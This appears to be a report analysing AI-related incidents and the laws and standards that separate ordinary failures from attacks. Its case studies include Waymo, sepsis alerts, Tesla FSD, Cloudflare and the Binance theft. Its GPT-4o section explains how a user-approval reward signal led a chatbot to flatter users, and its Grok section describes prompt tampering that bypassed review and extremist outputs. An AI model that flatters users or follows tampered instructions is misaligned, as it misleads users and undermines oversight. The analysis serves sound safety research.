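The cars usually recognised the dark lights, so the assumption that failed was about the operators. The confirmation step, which Waymo had introduced early in its deployment, had worked in smaller outages, when few cars needed help at once. Suppose operators can answer 20 requests a minute (an invented figure). If 10 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

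The surge in requests also slowed the hotline that emergency crews use to get a stalled car moved, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Because the same surge stalled the cars and slowed the hotline, a safety case could not have treated the two failures as independent.

Waymo had some warning, as the first lights went dark five hours before the requests built up. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting effective help, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

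Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark lights, according to a Waymo director in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). From July 2026, a state law required companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds. Before approving an expansion of Waymo's service in August, the California Public Utilities Commission also asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, according to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

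These repairs mostly concern dark traffic lights, but cars can block streets for other reasons. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, some ran out of charge and held up traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service there after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This supports organising the hazard analysis by losses, as Leveson recommends, because a heading such as "stalled cars block a street" would have prompted analysts to look for causes besides power cuts. Making the cars less hesitant everywhere would be a poor remedy, because they have also driven through construction zones, which led California to bar Waymo from freeways (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone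 incidents*).

### Sepsis warnings during the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients on their risk of developing sepsis and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and other hospitals over the same period.

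| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% and left the number of alerts at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model wrongly rated as sicker.

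Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures don't show which it was. Many patients really were very ill, since more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died. But a correct alert could still be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections and assumed that a patient who triggered an alert would usually need that response. If COVID-19 produced the same abnormal readings in patients who needed something else, the link between the readings and the care needed had changed, which is a concept shift.

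The nurses noticed the problem before any analysis of it was published. A drift monitor might have helped, depending on what it tracked. One that tracked the share of patients with an alert could have raised an alarm about a week earlier than one that tracked the total number of alerts, at least for the 24 hospitals combined. One week after the first case, the share had already risen above its usual 9% to 10%, but the total was still within its range for the previous two months because the hospitals were emptying.

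Switching off the alerts relieved the nurses but also removed any correct warnings. The model had other problems besides the pandemic. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version in two emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version on 227,091 hospital stays. Across four health systems, the chance that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it ranged from 82% to 92%, but staff still received many false alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

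A hospital can also change a model's data by changing its routines. Doctors often order a lactate blood test because they already suspect sepsis, so a model can learn to treat the order itself as a clue. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* points out that the clue weakens if the hospital starts requiring the test more often. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found a comparable effect in real records from one hospital, where the data shifted because staff changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests they ordered, for heart strain and blood clots. Two other hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, without causing a measurable shift. An engineer who watched only for new equipment would have missed the shift at the first hospital.

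Slower change may not prompt complaints. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and used on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case than it would have in the earlier period and raised seven more false alarms. A nurse who sees a few patients a day would probably not notice this, so the hospital has to compare predictions with diagnoses to detect it.

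### Cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from the system and relying on cameras alone. It added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating that software since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records also show further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

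In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), up from 2.4 million. The latest published step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July that gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 sets of questions. In it NHTSA still calls the problem an "alleged defect", so it had not yet decided whether the vehicles were defective.

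The system depended on the software being able to tell from the camera images when they had become unreliable. This is difficult because dust thick enough to hide a car may look like an empty, hazy road. A second kind of sensor could reveal the camera's error, much as the taxi's map can reveal a sign that its camera has missed. The system also depended on the driver having time to react. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a warning one second before a crash is nearly useless. NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

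Tesla started work on an update to improve the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

NHTSA thinks the crash count may be too low for part of the period, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all relevant crashes consistently. There is also no crash rate. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, but a rate for fog would require the miles driven in fog. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether that caused the system to miss more real dangers, a trade-off faced by anyone who sets a monitor's threshold.

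### An over-agreeable chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges mental health risks and the risk of emotional over-reliance but does not report how many people were harmed.

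The fault was in an OpenAI update that combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During this stage of training, the model learns to prefer answers that earn a higher total reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

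A small change might be enough to favor flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering one wins 15 to 12 when the users' points are added.

| Weight on users' approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
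| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The model still learns to be honest at 20% but learns to flatter at 30%. OpenAI had in effect assumed that people's approval of an answer was a good enough guide to whether it was good for them.

Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so it went ahead. But none of the tests was specifically for sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor check for it, because sycophantic answers are aimed at winning approval. After monitoring the released version for two days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements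 look good.

ChatGPT's users had also changed. OpenAI says people had begun to use it for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, but gives no figures. This change made the flattery more dangerous but did not cause it, since the updated model would presumably have praised a bad business plan or a clumsy poem too. For example, if the share of conversations about personal troubles had risen from 1% to 5%, and flattery did serious harm only in those, the same fault would have harmed five times as many people.

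Only the change in users meets the definition of ordinary change, because OpenAI made the update itself. Restoring the old model removed the fault, but people kept asking for personal advice. The old model's tests might not have covered such requests well either, so OpenAI could not treat the rollback as proof that the old model handled them safely.

OpenAI admitted in its first post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. These two problems are related, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, not how a month of such answers affects someone who has started to depend on them.

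### Whether an attack analysis would have found the weaknesses sooner

Apart from OpenAI's, the published accounts describe no attack analysis of the parts that failed, so the answers here are judgements made with hindsight.

An attack analysis would probably have helped Waymo. Security engineers routinely look for shared resources that an attacker could exhaust, such as Waymo's remote operators and hotline. Someone imagining an attack would naturally ask what happens if 500 cars request help at once, and people had already obstructed robotaxis on purpose. But it was also possible to foresee the problem without imagining an attacker. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls that he and a colleague had called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy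 Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, says that "California loses power all the time."

A security team would have more to contribute to Waymo's repair, because if cars stop asking for confirmation in regions marked as having a power cut, anyone who could forge the mark could switch off that check. The safety team's fix therefore gives the security team something new to protect, and linked arguments are meant to help teams share this sort of finding.

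An attack analysis would have been much less useful to the hospitals. It might have considered an attacker who tampers with patients' records or floods the staff with false alerts, and planning for the false alerts might have produced a rule about when to switch the alerts off. A hazard analysis of what happens when the model gives too many alerts could have led to the same rule more directly. The attack analysis would not have predicted that a new disease would change the patients in every hospital within weeks.

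In Tesla's case, a security team might have shone a bright lamp into the cameras and found that the software did not always detect the glare. But NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so ordinary road tests should have revealed the weakness too. Tesla may also have known about it already. In its July letter, NHTSA asks about "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had supplied that NHTSA considers relevant to the company's understanding of cameras' limits. If Tesla did understand those limits, another analysis would have added little, and the question is why the company did not do more about them.

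OpenAI's case is the most direct evidence, because the company did test for misuse. The safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although the company also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. None of these tests stopped the update. Qi and colleagues warn about this kind of imbalance. Analysts might have done better if they had considered who could manipulate the thumbs-up data, which would at least have drawn attention to the new signal. But they would have been looking for an organised group giving false ratings, and the ratings that helped to spoil the update probably came from ordinary people who sincerely liked the answers.

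## Incidents with an attacker, and incidents whose cause was misjudged

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a change it had made to one of its own databases caused problems that its engineers mistook for an attack.

### The Cloudflare outage

One Cloudflare product uses a machine-learning model to score whether each request to a website came from a person or an automated program (a bot). Website owners use the scores to decide which requests to block. The model works from a list of traits, called features. Cloudflare's machines receive this list as a file, and a database query writes a new version every five minutes.

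Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the failure on the day it happened:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables.
2. The query asked for the columns of a table with a certain name but didn't specify a database. Whoever wrote it had assumed that only one database would answer. Now it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, so the file contained duplicates.
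3. The software that routes traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit had looked generous.
4. The new file went over the limit. The software crashed instead of rejecting it, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

Cloudflare writes that the duplicates "more than" doubled the number of rows. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the file must have either more than tripled or already contained rows that the model did not use.

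Some customers still used an older version of the routing software, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. An engineer watching only for error pages would have missed this.

The engineers had good reasons to suspect an attack. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because the permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually, and each new file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on another company's equipment and shares nothing with Cloudflare's network. That was a coincidence, but such coincidences are rare, so the engineers were right to count it as evidence. Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service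 with traffic to overwhelm it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' traffic |
| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate, and try redirecting traffic and limiting accounts |
| 13:05 | They route two important services around the failing software, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
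| 14:30 | The old file is in place everywhere and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The engineers took more than two hours to find the cause, then restored most traffic within an hour. Cloudflare does not estimate how much delay the suspicion of an attack caused. It probably caused some, since limiting accounts is a better response to a flood of traffic than to a faulty file. The bypass at 13:05 helped half an hour before anyone was sure of the cause. The recovery then caused a smaller failure, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour.

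### Why the file travelled so fast, and the remedy

Cloudflare sends the feature file to its whole network within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. If it had sent each version to 1% of its machines first and waited ten minutes, the bad file would have crashed only those machines. But updates against new kinds of bot would then have reached the other 99% ten minutes later. The permission change was also partly a security improvement, so two measures against attackers together caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, though no attack was under way. Linking the safety and security arguments might have exposed the conflict, since a security team would list fast distribution as a strength and a safety team would ask what happens when the file is wrong.

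Cloudflare's main remedy is to check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks input from users. Programs normally check the size and form of user input and reject anything that fails. If the routing software had checked this file the same way, it would have counted the features, rejected the file and carried on with the previous one. The model might have been a little worse at recognising the newest bots, but the websites would have stayed up. Cloudflare also promised more switches that each turn off a single function across the whole network.

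Checking the file's size and form works against some attackers too, because the software would refuse an oversized file from an intruder. But an intruder who replaced a useful feature with a useless one would produce a file of the right size. To stop that, Cloudflare would need to control who can change the query and the file. Those controls would not have prevented the outage, because Cloudflare's own system produced the bad file and would have signed it as genuine.

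The taxi company could apply the same idea to its map of expected signs by having the taxi's computer refuse any update that deletes more than five stop signs. This would protect the taxi from a software fault that produced a half-empty map, and from an attacker who tried to delete many signs at once. A forged roadworks notice that removed one sign would still get through.

### Cones, mass bookings and a blackout

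In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video encouraging people in San Francisco to place traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis, which stops the cars. The group complained that robotaxis blocked buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic. According to Fortune (2023), the "Week of Cone" came just before a hearing on 13 July at which state regulators were likely to let Waymo and Cruise carry passengers around the clock.

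Two years later, a software engineer named Riley Walz persuaded 50 people to order a Waymo at the same moment to what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025). Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, SFist (2025) reported, or about $250 in total. Waymo stopped offering rides until the next morning, according to Fortune (2026), though Bedigan (2025) describes the closure as limited to the immediate area. Walz called it a denial-of-service attack, but nobody broke into anything, and each car drove to a customer, as its makers intended.

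To a bus driver stuck behind the cars, either stunt would look much like the jams during the blackout of December 2025.

| | Blackout | Cones | Mass booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the cars block the street | They are waiting for a reply from an operator | Somebody has put an object on the bonnet | Too many cars have driven into one dead end |
| What makes it more likely | Old equipment, storms, fires | Public anger, a coming decision, a popular video | A popular video, a low fee |
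| What would help | More operators, or fewer requests to them | Staff who can reach the car and remove the cone | A limit on the number of cars sent to one street |

The electricity company's records can give Waymo a rough rate for power cuts. A count of cones from the spring of 2023 would have been a poor guide to the second week of July, because the campaign coincided with the hearing. Waymo can also influence how often people organise mass bookings by raising its no-show fee, which would have no effect on the frequency of power cuts. At a fee of $50, the same prank would cost $2,500.

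Some of the remedies cover both kinds of cause. A limit on cars per street would also help after a concert, when hundreds of people actually want a ride from the same place, but it would not have helped the Waymos that ran out of charge on 4 July 2026. So even when causes are grouped under one hazard, each needs its own estimate of likelihood and often its own remedy.

### Two explanations of Grok's behaviour

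Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. xAI said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, its standing instructions, at about 3:15 that morning. The modified prompt instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It published the prompts and promised checks to keep employees from doing this again.

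KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported that Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July. This time xAI blamed an update to code upstream of Grok, which went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally restored old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. For 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, Grok was liable to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

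According to xAI, an insider caused the first failure and a software mistake caused the second. The May explanation is plausible, but xAI named neither the person nor a motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, people had bypassed xAI's controls twice in about three months, and a safety case that assumed nobody could change the prompt without approval would have been wrong both times.

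xAI's explanation of the July incident leaves out more. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July Musk wrote, in a post that Maginative reproduces, that several hours of work on the prompt had failed because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was discussing Grok's political tone in general, so his post doesn't directly contradict xAI, but it suggests that the model contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's public prompt earlier, over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk also called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which implies that some users were steering it. The July incident may therefore have involved a coding mistake, an instruction that xAI had approved, weaknesses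 in the model and people trying to provoke it, a combination that neither "ordinary change" nor "attack" fully describes.

xAI needed much the same protection in both cases, which was to review and test every change to Grok's instructions, however the change arrived. The tests would have had to differ, though. A few dozen everyday questions about sport or cooking would probably have exposed the May fault within minutes. But somebody who can bypass the review can probably bypass a test that runs before release, so xAI would have had to keep putting these questions to the live bot. In July the same questions might have produced normal answers, because the fault depended on the posts that Grok was reading. Testers would have needed to show it hateful posts and see whether it joined in. Publishing the prompt let outsiders notice the weekend's new instruction, but it was less use against old instructions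 that came in through other code.

### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 was clearly deliberate. Thieves took $6.34 billion, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The thieves had spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly through a fake job interview. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help take control of two developers' systems. Binance promised to cover customers' losses. By early November it had replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds, as Digital Journal (2026) reported in *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist*.

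AI had a limited part in this. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps used familiar methods and that "none of it required a model". He thinks the novelty is that the thieves turned the victim's own AI against it. Anadolu Agency's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that Binance has withheld some technical details so that other criminals can't use them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool malfunctioned or followed its instructions. If it followed them, no test of its accuracy would have revealed the danger, and the safety case would have needed claims about who could use the tool and which systems it could reach.

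A well-meant change may have made those claims harder to support. In late November, one of Binance's chief executives said the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them again, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). This does not show that the looser permissions helped the thieves. But when a team widens access to get a new tool working, it changes the conditions the security argument depends on, and it should tell the security team at the time.

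The public explanation also changed. On 30 October Binance's *Security Incident Update* attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention AI. The tool was first mentioned in the report of 3 November, which is preliminary, and an independent review is still to come.

Like Cloudflare, Binance struggled to stop the damage quickly. Nearly $400 million was gone by the time it noticed the large transfers and began to investigate, and another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the theft. An off switch that staff had already practiced using would have helped both companies, whatever the cause.

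### What incident databases record about intent

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about harm or near-harm involving AI. In July 2026 it showed intent labels for 988 incidents, under a scheme from MIT. An earlier scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, used different labels and covered 100 incidents.

| Label | MIT scheme | Earlier scheme |
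|---|---|---|
| Unintentional, or an accident | 560 (57%) | 72 (72%) |
| Intentional, or deliberate or expected | 416 (42%) | 4 (4%) |
| Other, or unclear | 12 (1%) | 24 (24%) |

The share of incidents classed as intentional rose from 4% to 42%, but this category includes more than attacks on AI systems. Under the MIT scheme, an incident is intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Cloning a voice to defraud a pensioner meets that definition, even though the AI works perfectly and nobody has attacked it. Cases of this kind now make up much of the database. MIT's tracker lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the systems involved, and shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

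The database's labels for type of risk give a better idea of how rare reported attacks on AI systems are. Such attacks come under "Privacy & Security", which has 76 incidents, or about 8%, including accidental leaks of personal data. Some attacks will be under other headings, since an editor might file an incident like the traffic cones under almost any of them. Labelling mistakes can also greatly distort the count for a small category. If the labeller wrongly put 3% of the incidents that belong elsewhere under this heading (an invented rate), they would make up about 27 of the 76.

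A language model assigns the MIT labels. It summarises each incident, classifies it and stores a short justification that people can check (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). Spot checks suggested that about 20% of its severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points, but Mylius gives no such figure for intent. MIT says the tool agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is limited reassurance, because people also find causes hard to judge. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

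The labels available to annotators matter too. Annotators using the earlier scheme marked about a quarter of incidents as unclear, while only 1% are classed as "other" under the newer one. The two sets of incidents differ, so part of that drop may be real. But news reports often don't establish intent, so a labeller who almost always decides one way or the other must sometimes be guessing. *RiskNet* (2026), a large data set of AI incidents from the news, labels intent only as "intentional" or "unintentional".

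The incidents in a database also depend on its rules. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three databases and removes ordinary computer failures unless AI helped cause the harm. An editor could reasonably include or exclude the Cloudflare incident under that rule, because the file belonged to a machine-learning model but the crash happened in the software that loaded it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 6,297 security records and 342 records of harm. That ratio of 18 to 1 is weak evidence of whether attacks or accidents are more common, because the security records come from catalogues where engineers list software weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. None of these proportions is a sound basis for estimating how many of the taxi company's own alarms come from attacks.

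Better reporting would help only up to a point. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that even the company involved may be unable to learn some facts about an incident, for instance because somebody has destroyed the logs. Binance's attackers did remove traces of their first break-in. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, which is why the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes instead of choosing one.

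One of those schemes, which deals with technical causes, requires annotators to mark each cause as "known" or "potential". Intent labels could work the same way. For the Grok incident in May 2025, an editor could mark as "known" that the prompt changed and that xAI called the change unauthorised. The editor could mark as "potential" the claim that an employee meant to make Grok spread a political message. The label for Binance's AI tool would also have needed a date, because on 30 October there was no public sign that the theft involved AI.

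## How laws, standards and company rules divide the work

A manufacturer has to know before anything goes wrong which rules cover ordinary change and which cover deliberate attack. European AI law, the main standards for cars and US rules for medical devices all treat the two separately. They differ in how much proof they require for each, and in whether the people doing the two analyses have to talk to each other.

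### Two paragraphs of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides university admissions. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, and it treats errors and attacks differently.

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities |
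| Standard | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions that suit the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | Technical and organisational, possibly including backups and fail-safe plans | Technical, against poisoned data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws |

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 of Article 15 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines treated resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity only when it drafted the AI Act. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both accidents and attacks. A certificate under that law can count as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so one procedure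 uses "cybersecurity" in two senses.

The wording is stricter about errors than about attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest the reason is that a provider has more control over errors than over what outsiders do. This is only partly convincing, because no hospital software company could control the arrival of COVID-19, while xAI could control who edited Grok's prompt.

Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, although other EU cybersecurity laws require organisational ones too. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act implicitly requires organisational solutions. For the taxi company, some of the best protections against a dishonest labeller are organisational, such as having a second person check a sample of the labels.

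The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves a gap. An employee who deliberately alters a chatbot's instructions is not obviously a third party, and her act is not an error or a fault. On a literal reading, neither paragraph covers tampering like that xAI described in May 2025. The taxi company's labeller is a third party but is authorised to label the pictures. A regulator would probably still apply paragraph 5 to the labeller, because that paragraph lists data poisoning without specifying who does it.

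The two paragraphs can also overlap. Nolte and colleagues note that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning, and propose limiting it to flaws that someone could exploit. Under that definition, if a sign detector fails on yellow squares because its training data included so few, it has a model flaw even if nobody has attacked it. The company would have to deal with the same weakness under both paragraphs.

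Combining the evidence is also difficult. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a provider to assess each component of a system and then combine the results. They warn that the components' protections may depend on one another. For example, the taxi's camera and map could each pass when assessed alone but fail together under attack.

### Dates and exemptions

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

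Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not directly apply to cars, which are in a separate group of products. Under the amendment, the laws for these products will include corresponding requirements "in due course". The amendment also moves machinery into this group and sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for machinery's new requirements, but none for cars. The taxi company therefore can't treat compliance with Article 15 as the legal test for its sign detector.

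The rules also exempt older systems. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the provider significantly changes the system's design. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) The exemption doesn't account well for ordinary change, which can make a system unsafe even if its design stays the same. A new disease or a newly published attack would not bring an old system under Article 15, but a major redesign to address either might. Some providers could therefore have a reason to delay the redesign.

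The amendment is meant to keep companies from having to prove the same thing twice. A system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This saves work but may put the security evidence in a different file from the evidence about errors. Companies can also assess AI risks within the risk management they already do for other product laws, which makes it easier to keep the two kinds of evidence together.

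### Two European drafts, one risk process

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has approved for the purpose, are presumed to comply with the Act. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for separate robustness and cybersecurity specifications. The original deadline was April 2025. In May 2026 the two bodies sent out a cybersecurity draft and a risk management draft for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the cybersecurity standard. A 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows a quality management standard as finished but both drafts as still in development.

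The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports paragraph 5. It has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each type of attack the paragraph lists. A company would test whether its system resists poisoning and adversarial inputs, state what it assumes the attacker knows, and set criteria for passing. It would also document its threats, vulnerabilities and measures. The draft leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. To separate the two, Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if replacing the AI model with hand-written rules would remove it. That includes the yellow-square backdoor but not a stolen password for the firmware server.

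The other draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes one process for all risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers foreseeable misuse, which "can be intentional or unintentional". That would cover the actions of the 50 people who sent Waymos to a dead-end street, since they meant to disrupt the service but used the app as any customer would. The draft doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, so companies have to set their own criteria.

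The two drafts do connect. The cybersecurity draft states that it sets up no separate risk management system and that its findings "can be considered" in the overall process. In standards, "can" expresses a possibility, so a company may bring the two analyses together but does not have to.

Both drafts define risk as probability combined with severity. This definition does not require an exact probability, but a team that has to rank the risks from a dishonest labeller and a dirty lens on one scale may be tempted to invent one for the labeller.

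Companies are most likely to duplicate work in monitoring. According to the cybersecurity draft, detection relies on signs such as unusual data and departures from expected behaviour, which a drift monitor also checks for. The taxi company could build one monitor and cite it in both files, with separate detection rates for fog and tampering.

### Three standards for cars

Car companies divide similar work among three international standards.

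| Standard | What it covers | What the company has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A function that is not good enough for the road, although nothing has broken | Evidence that known dangerous situations pose an acceptable risk, and a search for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors and weak performance in AI components | A safety argument with evidence about data, training, testing and use |
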